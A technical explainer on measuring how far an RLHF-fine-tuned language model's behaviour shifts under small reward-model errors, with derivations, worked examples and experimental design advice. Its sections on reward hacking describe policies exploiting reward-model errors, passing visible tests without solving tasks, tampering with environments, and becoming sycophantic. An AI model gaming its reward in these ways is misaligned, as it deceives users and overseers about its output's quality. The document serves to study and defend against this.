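# Measuring how far a fine-tuned model's behavior shifts under small reward-model errors

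## How a reward model steers fine-tuning, and what counts as a small error

Reward-based fine-tuning is the stage of language-model training that adjusts the model using a numerical score rather than a text to imitate. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human judgments that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. Training raises the probability of responses with high scores. The score is a proxy for something hard to measure, such as whether people would find the answer useful, so it is always somewhat wrong. Policy sensitivity is the change in the trained model's behavior per unit of change in the reward. There is no standard procedure for measuring it, and any procedure must first establish where the reward enters training and what counts as a small difference in reward.

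### From preferences to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, largely by having it imitate good answers. They then collect preference data, in which people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and train a reward model on those choices. In the third step, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model toward higher scores. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reference policy is the same model as it was before the third step.

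People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). But comparisons don't include scores, so the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, a person prefers the first with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) over the data. The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

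The predicted choices and the loss depend only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score changes neither. Liu and colleagues conclude that preference data can identify only reward differences.

To build a reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a linear layer called the head. The head turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response (4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B) into a single score.

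### From a score to an update

The last step of the pipeline seeks the policy that maximizes, on average over prompts,

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gave one time in a thousand, the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a smaller β lets the reward move the policy further from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the model that produced the training comparisons and exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

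The penalty can fail when the reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not vanishingly rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, in this case, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the reference policy. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, so the theorem probably doesn't apply to those models, but it could apply to future rewards.

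Algorithms approach the maximum by sampling. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which the policy produces a group of responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score. If a response is considered on its own, a small policy-gradient step changes its log-probability by roughly the step size times the advantage times a nonnegative quantity. The sign of the advantage therefore determines whether the response becomes more or less likely.

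Suppose four responses score 2.0, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.1, for a mean of 1.0. The right-hand columns of the table show the same group when the reward model overrates response C by 0.5, which raises the mean to 1.125.

| Response | Score | Advantage | Score with C overrated | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +1.0 | 2.0 | +0.875 |
| B | 1.1 | +0.1 | 1.1 | −0.025 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.3 | +0.175 |
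| D | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | −1.025 |

Training now reinforces C instead of suppressing it. It also begins to suppress B, even though B's score did not change. An error in one response's score shifts the group mean, which changes the other responses' advantages, and the advantages of responses near the mean change sign first. If the reward model had overrated all four responses by 0.5, no advantage would have changed. Ono and colleagues assume that these sign flips often cause a policy to go wrong. This is plausible, but the table gives a reason for caution, since a response that flips because it is near the mean, like B, is pushed only weakly in the wrong direction.

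A reward model can also steer a language model without training it. In best-of-n selection, the language model draws n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. The resulting distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n nats from the reference policy, which comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Researchers like the method because they can vary the strength of optimization by changing one integer, n.

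A verifier can replace the reward model where answers are checkable, as in mathematics or programming. It marks each response right or wrong, and the rest of the training process stays the same. If one response in a group of four passes, its advantage is +0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. If the verifier wrongly passes another, those two each get +0.5 and the remaining two get −0.5. A wrong verdict is therefore never a small error for the misjudged response, so a verifier's errors can be small only if they are rare.

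Leading models no longer come from a single pass through this pipeline. Lambert describes recipes in which developers train many specialist models with different rewards, then distill them into one. One reward acting on one policy is therefore a simplification, but it is the setting in which sensitivity is clearly defined.

### Three meanings of a small error

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error over test data. The common measure is accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Another is the mean squared difference between the reward model's score and the true reward.

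These averages can disagree. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the ranking of pairs or the responses that best-of-n selects. (The multiplication does matter under the KL-penalized objective, where it has the same effect as dividing β by ten.) The choice of average also changes the theory. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assumed a small squared error and found that best-of-n generally falls short of the best achievable result. Sriraman and Block assume a small pairwise error, count wins instead of average reward, and conclude that a well-chosen n is optimal. Both papers find that too large an n does harm.

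Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. A slight error can also reorder nearly equal scores.

Under a much stricter standard, the error counts as small only if the gap between the score and the true reward stays below some bound for every possible response. Sampling cannot establish this, because there are far too many possible responses to check, and the largest errors may occur on responses the reference policy almost never produces.

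Error can also be measured by how far the reward model's weights would have to move to change some outcome. Ono and colleagues, for instance, look for the smallest movement that flips the sign of a response's advantage. This measure is convenient because the weights are available and the calculation doesn't require the true reward. However, the size of a weight change is only loosely related to the size of the error in the score. If the head's weights move by a vector of length ε, the score gap between two responses changes by at most ε times the distance between their internal representations. The same movement can therefore be negligible for two paraphrases and large for two answers that have little in common. And if the representation contains no information about, for example, whether a citation is genuine, no change to the head will correct a reward model that overlooks fake ones.

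*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the average error is tiny but the error on particular responses is large. A model usually gives a good answer, with a true reward of 0, but with a small probability it gives one of several bad responses, each with a true reward of −1. The reward model correctly scores the good answer at 0 but gives every bad response a positive score.

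Suppose the bad responses appear once in a thousand responses and the reward model scores them +1. The average error over the model's own responses is then 0.002, and the mean squared error is 0.004. If a tester draws pairs of responses from the model, the reward model gets about 99.8 percent of them right. A sample of 500 single responses would, more likely than not, contain no bad response. Yet the error on each bad response is 2, twice the difference in value between a good answer and a bad one.

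Optimization makes these bad responses more common. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales, so bad responses make up 0.3 percent of its output at β = 1, 13 percent at β = 0.2 and 96 percent at β = 0.1. Best-of-n selection returns a bad response 1.6 percent of the time at n = 16 and 63 percent of the time at n = 1,000. It matters that the error systematically favors the same recognizable responses rather than being random.

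The arithmetic is a simplified example, but Dandapanthula and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When they corrected the reward using expert labels on the base model's typical outputs, the policy kept exploiting the remaining errors. This happened less when they used labels on outputs chosen to cover what the policy might produce as it was optimized.

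Huang and colleagues show that for any method of selecting responses, there are cases in which the selected response falls short of a good comparison policy by at least a quarter of √(C × mean squared error). C, the coverage coefficient, is large when the comparison policy favors responses that the reference policy rarely gives. With a mean squared error of 0.004, the shortfall in those cases is at least 0.06 when C is 16 and at least 0.5 when C is 1,000. An average error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far from the reference policy the optimization is meant to go.

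### What a high sensitivity means

The toy model also shows that one policy can be much worse than another yet less sensitive to small changes in the reward. With β still at 0.1, if the reward model scores the bad responses +0.69, they make up about half of the trained policy's output. Raising their score by 0.1 increases that share to 73 percent, and lowering it by 0.1 reduces the share to 27 percent. If the score is +2 instead, bad responses make up more than 99.99 percent of the output, and a change of 0.1 in either direction moves their share by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

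A high reading means that the behavior depends on reward differences about as small as the perturbation, so anyone who relies on the behavior is relying on the reward model to have got those differences right. It does not show that the reward model got them wrong, or that the behavior before or after the change is bad. A low reading means that errors of the size and kind tested would not have altered the outcome, which is reassuring only if the outcome was already good.

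Harmless sensitivity to small reward changes is probably common. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, found that ties make the map from reward functions to optimal policies unstable. When several responses have almost the same value, a minute change in the reward can switch the policy from one to another. The switch is harmless if the responses are equally good proofs of the same theorem. Designers can even use this sensitivity, since a small bonus for correct formatting or a small penalty for wordiness may tip the policy toward the better of two nearly equal responses. Xu also proved that adding a reward for randomness, known as entropy regularization, restores continuity but makes the policy somewhat less optimal. The KL penalty has a similar smoothing effect in the toy model, where the share of bad responses rises gradually from 27 to 73 percent instead of jumping from none to all.

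### Reward hacking and the gold-reward test

Sensitivity to small reward-model errors is most concerning when it enables reward hacking, which the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines as a policy improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. Reward hacking includes exploiting a learned reward, passing the visible tests without solving the task, tampering with the code's execution environment, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. Small reward-model errors are most directly relevant to exploiting a learned reward, while tampering with the environment is largely a software security problem.

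Detecting reward hacking requires a better judge than the reward used in training, and collecting enough human judgments is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense with a design that researchers still use. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and tracked the policy's proxy and gold scores.

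The gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are fitted constants. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty behaved like early stopping, since the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same whatever the penalty. They warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimization under the two methods.

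*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. By that rule, ten times as many comparisons justify moving only about 2.3 nats further from the reference policy.

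This design suits sensitivity measurements because the experimenter can look up the gold reward of any response, compute the proxy's error there, and add a further error of known size. It leaves out the gap between the gold reward and what people want, which Gao and colleagues named as the main limitation of their study. They also suspected that reward models resemble one another more than they resemble human judges. If the gold and proxy models share a flaw, a policy that exploits it will raise both scores, and the test will record an improvement.

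## Calculating the expected shift before any training

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, which gives the optimal policy for a given reference policy, reward and value of β. Adding an error to the reward and solving again shows how the optimal policy changes. This takes far less compute than a training run and shows which errors could matter. But it describes only the optimum, and a real training run may end somewhere else.

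### The optimal policy

Take one prompt. Let π₀(y) be the reference policy's probability of giving response y, r(y) the reward for y, and π(y) the new policy's probability. The objective for this prompt is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

and the probabilities π(y) must sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for maximizing under a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

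r(y) − β[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Since β and λ are the same for every response, log π(y) must equal log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Exponentiating gives

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z = Σ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities sum to 1. (Some papers write the formula with the inverse of β, so that a larger coefficient means a weaker penalty.) Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat this as an update of beliefs, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as evidence.

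Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the same result and also shows how far other policies fall short of the optimum. If the reward has an upper bound and the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, the objective for any policy q equals β log Z − β KL(q ‖ π). The divergence is zero only when q and π are identical, so π is the only optimum, and the objective for any other policy is lower by exactly β times its divergence from π.

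### The effect of an added error

Now suppose the reward model assigns r(y) + δ(y) instead of r(y). Substituting this into the formula gives a new optimal policy

π′(y) = π(y) e^(δ(y)/β) / E[e^(δ/β)],

where E is the average over responses drawn from π. The original reward has dropped out, except through its effect on π. The error acts on the policy that the correct reward would have produced, not on the reference policy, so a calculation that uses reference-policy samples without reweighting them by e^(r/β) answers a different question.

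An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels, as it does in the advantages. A reward model that scores answers to medical questions too high and answers to legal questions too low therefore does not change this optimum, as long as the error is the same for every answer to the same question.

If |δ| is at most ε for every response, no log-probability changes by more than 2ε/β. The factor e^(δ/β) and the rescaling each contribute at most ε/β. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, a response's probability could rise or fall by a factor of at most 7.4. Because adding the same constant to every error has no effect, 2ε can be replaced by the gap between the largest and smallest errors.

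For small errors there is a simpler formula for the average of any measurable behavior f, such as length or the presence of an apology. When δ/β is small, the reweighting factor is approximately 1 + (δ − average δ)/β. Multiplying by f and averaging gives

change in average f ≈ Cov(f, δ)/β,

where the covariance is over responses to one prompt under π. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is approximately Var(δ)/(2β²). (A covariance of the same kind appears when the perturbation is a change to a single training example.)

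Suppose response lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words and the reward model wrongly adds 0.001 per word. The error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a covariance with length of 10. At β = 0.1, the average response becomes 100 words longer and the KL shift is 0.5 nats. A random error with the same standard deviation also moves the policy by about 0.5 nats, but its covariance with length is close to zero, so the average length barely changes. The KL shift measures only how much the policy moves overall, so the covariance is needed to estimate the change in a particular behavior.

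When the error affects a single response, the covariance formula reduces to a derivative that *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) calls the sensitivity of the policy. If the response has probability π, that probability changes by π(1 − π)/β per unit change in the response's own reward. The derivative peaks at π = 0.5 and is close to zero for responses almost certain or almost impossible.

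Dymetman's identity implies that the policy that is optimal for the flawed reward falls short of the best policy by β times the KL shift, when both are judged by the correct reward and the same penalty. This loss is about Var(δ)/(2β) when the error is small, so halving a small error cuts the loss to a quarter. This is why *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* can prove that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of preference comparisons n grows, even though errors in estimated rewards usually shrink only as 1/√n. However, the constants in that theorem are too large for forecasting. With rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.1, perfect coverage and only two candidate reward functions, the upper bound on the loss at 95 percent confidence stays above 1 until n reaches about 258,000.

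### Two examples, and where the approximation fails

If a prompt has two equally good answers, each with probability 0.5, and the reward model overrates one of them by 0.1, that answer's new probability is 1/(1 + e^(−0.1/β)). In a second case, a response has probability 0.0001 and the reward model overrates it by 1, while all the other responses tie. The table compares the exact results with the small-error formulas.

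| Case | New probability | Small-error estimate | KL shift (nats) | Small-error estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal answers, β = 1 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.0012 | 0.0013 |
| Two equal answers, β = 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| Two equal answers, β = 0.01 | 0.99995 | 3.0 | 0.69 | 12.5 |
| Rare response, β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.0011 | 5.7 | 0.005 |

At β = 0.01, the estimate for the equal answers is an impossible probability, so the user can see that the formula no longer applies. The failure for the rare response is more dangerous because the estimate looks reasonable. The estimated rise is only from 0.0001 to 0.0011, but the response comes to dominate the output. This happens because the derivative π(1 − π)/β is tiny at the starting point and becomes 2,500 times as large by the time the response reaches a probability of one half.

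Moving almost all the probability to one of two equal answers at β = 0.01 lowers the correct objective by only 0.007, while the shift toward the rare response lowers it by 0.57. That loss comes only from the departure from the reference policy, since the example assumes that the rare response is as good as the others. If the rare response were harmful, the loss would be greater.

A response with probability p under the reference policy makes up half of the fine-tuned model's output when its score exceeds the others by β log((1 − p)/p). At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.92 for a response with probability one in ten thousand and 1.38 for one in a million. Making the response ten times as rare raises the threshold by only 0.23, so rarity under the reference policy is weak protection when β is small. The theorem by Kwa and colleagues covers an extreme case of the same mechanism, in which the errors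 are heavy-tailed.

The bound based on the largest error does reveal this danger. The errors span a range of 1, so the bound allows a log-probability to rise by up to 10, and the rare response's log-probability rises by 8.8. But sampling cannot establish the size of the largest error.

### Estimating the shift from samples

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so in practice the calculation uses a sample. Aouad and colleagues did this to check whether their scaling results depended on best-of-n selection. They drew 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy, weighted each by e^(r/β), and computed the weighted gold reward and KL divergence. The gold reward followed the same square-root pattern as under best-of-n.

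To measure sensitivity with the same pool, an experimenter computes one set of weights from r and another from r + δ, then compares the two weighted averages of the behavior. This avoids the small-error approximation. It also requires no further generation, so trying another error or another β takes almost no compute.

Estimating the shift from a pool of samples does not solve the problem of rare responses. A pool of 8,192 has a 44 percent chance of missing a response whose probability before training is 0.0001. If the response's correct probability after training is 69 percent, the estimate is zero when the pool misses it, 73 percent when it appears once, and 84 percent when it appears twice. A weighted average that depends on a handful of samples is a useful warning sign, but an experimenter can see it only if the pool contains the response. The pool also cannot represent a policy more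 than log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, from its starting point.

For short answers, writing a suspicious response by hand and computing its exact probability under the language model avoids the need for sampling. For longer responses, p should be the total probability of all responses that share the error, because a reward model that overrates one fabricated citation probably overrates thousands of similar ones. The exact text of a single response of 100 tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces) might have a probability of e^(−100), and the threshold formula would then require an enormous overscore. Finding the total probability requires sampling, or a search aimed at responses that share the error.

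### When there is no penalty

The formulas divide by β, so they do not cover training without a KL penalty. This case matters in practice because, as Dymetman notes, some researchers working on long mathematical reasoning advocate dropping the penalty as too conservative. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2022 that maximizing reward alone collapses a language model onto a narrow set of outputs. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that output diversity kept declining without the penalty, and that adding it preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy.

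Xu's *The Policy Cliff* supplies the theory for this case. It treats text generation as a sequence of decisions, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Each step can earn a reward, and a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. The value of an action is the largest total discounted reward achievable after taking it. The theorems assume that the sets of states and actions are compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and that rewards and transitions are continuous. A finite vocabulary and a maximum length satisfy these conditions.

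If two reward functions never differ by more than ε, their optimal values never differ by more than ε/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of an error of ε at every step. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100ε. If the reward is a single undiscounted score for the whole response, the best achievable score instead changes by at most ε.

The best action can change abruptly as rewards change. Xu proves that the optimal policy is continuous where the best action is unique and remains unique under nearby rewards. With a finite vocabulary, this means that a small enough error leaves the best token unchanged. If the best token's value exceeds the next highest by g, that token stays best as long as every value changes by less than g/2.

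Xu proves that the policy can jump at a tie by constructing a reward error that causes the jump. Xu raises the value of one tied action by a small amount ε, leaves the values of the other tied actions unchanged, and works backward to a reward function that produces those values. The new reward function is within (1 + γ)ε of the old one, so it can be made as close as desired by shrinking ε. Choosing at random among the tied actions does not prevent the jump. If m actions tie and the error makes one of them uniquely best, a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability moves to that action, which is half for two actions and 90 percent for ten.

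A small enough reward error can make the optimal policy jump only between actions that were already tied or nearly tied. In the single-score case, the policy that is optimal for the flawed reward scores at most 2ε below the optimum on the original reward. Even a large jump in behavior therefore changes the reward little, and it matters only if the tied responses differ in something the reward leaves out. Xu describes a reward that checks only whether an answer is correct. Answers that follow the user's formatting instructions then tie with answers that ignore them, so a policy can be optimal for the training reward but not for the complete one.

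Xu also derives a bound for entropy regularization. If the bonus for randomness has weight α, the fraction of probability that can move at any step is at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)). The regularized policy is less optimal because it sometimes chooses tokens with lower values, including ones that lead to subtly wrong statements.

The KL penalty has the same smoothing effect. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes the identity that explains why. Penalizing KL divergence is equivalent to adding an entropy bonus and a fixed bonus for responses the reference policy favors. The fixed bonus doesn't depend on the reward, so Xu's argument still applies, and for a single-score reward at most ε/(2β) of the probability can move. In the example with two equal answers, an error of 0.1 on one is equivalent to errors of +0.05 and −0.05, so ε is 0.05. At β = 0.1 the bound is 0.25 and the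 actual movement is 0.23. At β = 0.01 the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because the movement can never exceed 1. The policy still changes continuously with the reward, but so steeply that an experimenter who can't measure errors smaller than 0.1 would see a jump.

Xu also retrained models with slightly altered rewards, but the theorems do not depend on those experiments. Xu acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically tested the paper's quantitative predictions.

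### Why right-or-wrong rewards create ties

A verifier gives every correct solution the same reward, regardless of length or style. So whenever several next tokens can still lead to a correct answer, they all have the same optimal value, apart from any effect of discounting. Xu stresses that the instability comes from these ties, not from the abrupt step between 0 and 1. Learned reward models rarely produce exact ties, but a gap smaller than the error has much the same effect.

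Dymetman shows that without a penalty, infinitely many policies achieve a perfect pass rate, and the reward does not distinguish between them. For example, one always gives the same correct answer, and another keeps the full variety of the reference policy's correct answers. With a penalty, the optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model as β approaches zero. The filtered model is the reference policy with all failing responses removed and the passing ones kept in their original proportions.

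This limit shows how much damage a verifier's mistakes can do at the optimum. Suppose the reference policy answers correctly 10 percent of the time and gives a wrong answer that the verifier passes 0.1 percent of the time. These wrong answers make up 1 percent of the filtered model's output. Optimization cannot favor them over the correct answers because both get the same reward, whereas a learned reward model can score a bad response above every good one. On a harder prompt where only 0.01 percent of responses are correct, the same rate of wrongly passed answers makes up 91 percent of the output. A verifier's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the policy, which depends on the ratio of wrongly passed answers to correct ones on each prompt.

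The same β can also have very different effects on different prompts. In Dymetman's formula, reaching a 90 percent pass rate requires β = 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10 percent of the time and β = 0.45 if it passes half the time. A sensitivity measured at one β on easy prompts therefore does not apply to hard ones.

### How far a real training run follows the theory

The closed form assumes the policy can assign any probability to any response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, as only an approximate optimizer of the objective, with possible errors from sampling, credit assignment and the update itself. Dymetman distinguishes between the network being unable to represent the optimal policy and training failing to find the best policy the network can represent.

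Dymetman illustrates both with a model small enough to compute exactly. It produces sequences of three symbols, and the verifier passes the nine of the 27 possible sequences whose first and last symbols match. The model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't reproduce the filtered model. At β = 0.2, training put 97 percent of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol, whereas the filtered model would have given about half to the other six valid sequences. At β = 0.1, training put 97 percent on a single sequence. Some collapse also occurred at small β when the model could represent the filtered model, so limited capacity was not the only cause.

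*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) provides similar evidence from a language model. The paper starts with a model that solves database queries in five styles, then trains it using GRPO, the group-based algorithm common in reasoning training, with the usual KL penalty. In 32 answers per question from each model, the original used all five styles, while most of the trained model's answers were in one. If the styles were equally accurate, the closed form would have kept them in their original proportions. If one was more accurate, some concentration would have been optimal, so the experiment suggests a departure from the theory but doesn't measure its size.

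A policy can collapse even when training reaches the optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a weak penalty and equal rewards, the optimal policy itself tends to be concentrated. The closed form implies that if the reference policy gives one correct answer a thousand times as often as another with the same reward, the optimal policy does too, at every β.

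When real training breaks ties, the closed form cannot predict which response will win. Xu points out that random sampling of training data acts as a constant small perturbation, which can push a policy toward different tied solutions in different runs. Near a tie, changing the random seed may therefore have as much effect as changing the reward, and a predicted shift is hard to confirm unless it is larger than the variation between seeds.

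Real runs also stop before they reach the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes idealized learning dynamics in which the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly. Suppose each step adds the step size times the reward to each response's log-probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t steps of size η without a penalty, the policy is exactly the closed-form policy with β = 1/(ηt). Stopping early then has the same effect as a larger β, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that their KL penalty behaved like early stopping. Sensitivity to a small reward error should therefore grow with training length.

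Ordinary policy-gradient training departs from the closed form most for rare responses, because it can reinforce only what the policy samples. A run that draws 160 responses to a prompt has a 1.6 percent chance of sampling a response with probability 0.0001. On that prompt alone, an overscored response this rare would probably never begin to take over as the closed form predicts. But prompts share the network's parameters, so if the response reflects a general habit, such as flattering the user, reinforcing it on one prompt can make it more likely on others. If the habit has probability 0.0001 on each prompt, a run that draws 16 responses to each of 10,000 prompts will sample it about 16 times. The closed form treats each prompt separately, so it can overstate the risk from an isolated error and understate how fast a systematic one spreads.

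Training can also stall where rewards barely vary. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on response length and the network. If nearly all of a policy's likely responses have the same reward, the prompt contributes almost nothing to training, even when much better responses exist. The result also covers PPO.

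They tested this on seven text-generation datasets with GPT-2 and T5-base, both small models by current standards. Three datasets contained many prompts with low rewards and almost no variation. On one of them, NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward variation and the change in its average reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning but only 0.05 when the model trained on example answers. Briefly training the model to imitate example answers before reinforcement learning helped, on some datasets even with only 1 percent of the prompts. In 2025, Razin and colleagues extended the argument from prompts to reward models. Reward variation depends on which responses the language model gives, so a reward model that works well for training one language model can work poorly for another.

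The gradient from a flawed reward is the gradient from the correct reward plus the gradient from the error, so an error that hardly varies across the policy's current responses has little effect at first, even if it changes the optimum a lot. However, if the correct rewards hardly vary either, the error may supply most of the gradient. The original version of GRPO makes this worse because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group. Suppose four responses deserve the same score and the reward model overrates one by 0.1. Its advantage is 0.075 before the division and 1.73 after it. An error of 1 would also produce an advantage of 1.73, although the closed form gives very different results for the two errors.

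Finally, β may change during training. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust it to keep the KL divergence near a target. A reward error that moves the policy further then leads to a larger β, which counteracts part of the shift. In that case it makes more sense to calculate how common a behavior could become within a KL limit. Dymetman's formula for the minimum KL divergence needed to raise a pass rate applies to any class of responses. Raising the class's probability from p to q requires at least q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) nats. A limit of 1 nat would keep the rare response in the earlier example to about 15.5 percent of the output, instead of 69 percent. But developers usually set the target for the average over prompts, so a policy that barely moves on most prompts can still diverge on a few by the 5.7 nats needed to reach 69 percent.

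## Choosing the perturbation, the behavior to record and the baseline

An experimenter can find out what a reward error does in a real training run by training policies on the original reward and on an altered one, then comparing the policies. Choices made before training affect what the comparison can show.

### What to change

Each way of altering a reward imitates a different real error.

| Change to the reward | Real error it imitates | What determines its size |
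|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the scores | Raters or judges who are inconsistent for reasons unrelated to the response | The standard deviation of the noise |
| A fixed bonus for one feature, such as length | A systematic preference that the reward model picked up from its data | The bonus and how common the feature is |
| A new random seed for training the reward model | Arbitrary differences between reward models that fit the same data equally well | Nothing the experimenter sets, so it has to be measured afterwards |
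| A small movement of the reward model's weights | Weights that the training data determine only loosely | The length and direction of the movement |
| Altered preference labels | Labeling mistakes, or a different group of raters | The share of labels changed, and which ones |
| A change to one component of a combined reward | A badly chosen weight or a flawed new component | The change in the component's scores or weight |

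Experimenters can base the bonus they test on a bias found in real training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward favored outputs with the creature words over outputs for the same task without them. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) used a similar comparison in multilingual training and found that answers in Latin script earned 0.168 more reward on average than other answers to the same prompt. That estimate comes mostly from early in training, when the policy still used both scripts for the same prompt. An experimenter should therefore measure a bias on responses from the reference policy, before training removes the contrast.

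Changing one component of a combined reward can change the influence of the others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes made at the same time weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. An experiment that adds a component should keep everything else fixed and state whether the old components kept their original weights.

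### Putting the sizes on one scale

A noise level, a bonus and a percentage of flipped labels are not directly comparable. But each produces a difference δ between the altered and original scores, and the experimenter can compute δ on a shared pool of responses. A convenient measure of size is

standard deviation of δ within a prompt ÷ standard deviation of the original reward within that prompt,

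averaged over prompts. This ignores any error that is the same for every response to a prompt, as training does. Dividing by the reward's own spread is necessary because the units of reward are arbitrary, and Razin and colleagues normalize reward models before comparing them for the same reason.

The standard deviation of reward over a whole dataset is the wrong unit for measuring reward errors, because much of it reflects differences between prompts. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), only about 16 to 24 percent of the total reward variance on medical and science questions was within prompts, so an error of 0.1 overall standard deviations would be 0.20 to 0.25 within-prompt standard deviations. The differences in reward between prompts may also have little to do with quality. *Poolwise* (2026) compared each prompt's average reward with its average human rating, using separate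 responses for the two averages. The correlation was 0.22 to 0.31 on one dataset and at most 0.09 on another.

Errors of equal size on this scale can have very different effects. A bonus b for a feature that appears in a fraction q of responses has a standard deviation of b√(q(1 − q)). For a standard deviation of 0.2, the bonus must be 0.4 if half the responses have the feature and about 2 if only 1 percent do. The larger bonus on the rarer feature is the kind of error that looks minor before training and dominates afterwards. Aouad and colleagues also found that gold rewards within a prompt need not follow a normal distribution, so the standard deviation alone does not describe how far the best responses stand out. The largest errors and the feature's frequency are therefore worth reporting alongside the standardized size.

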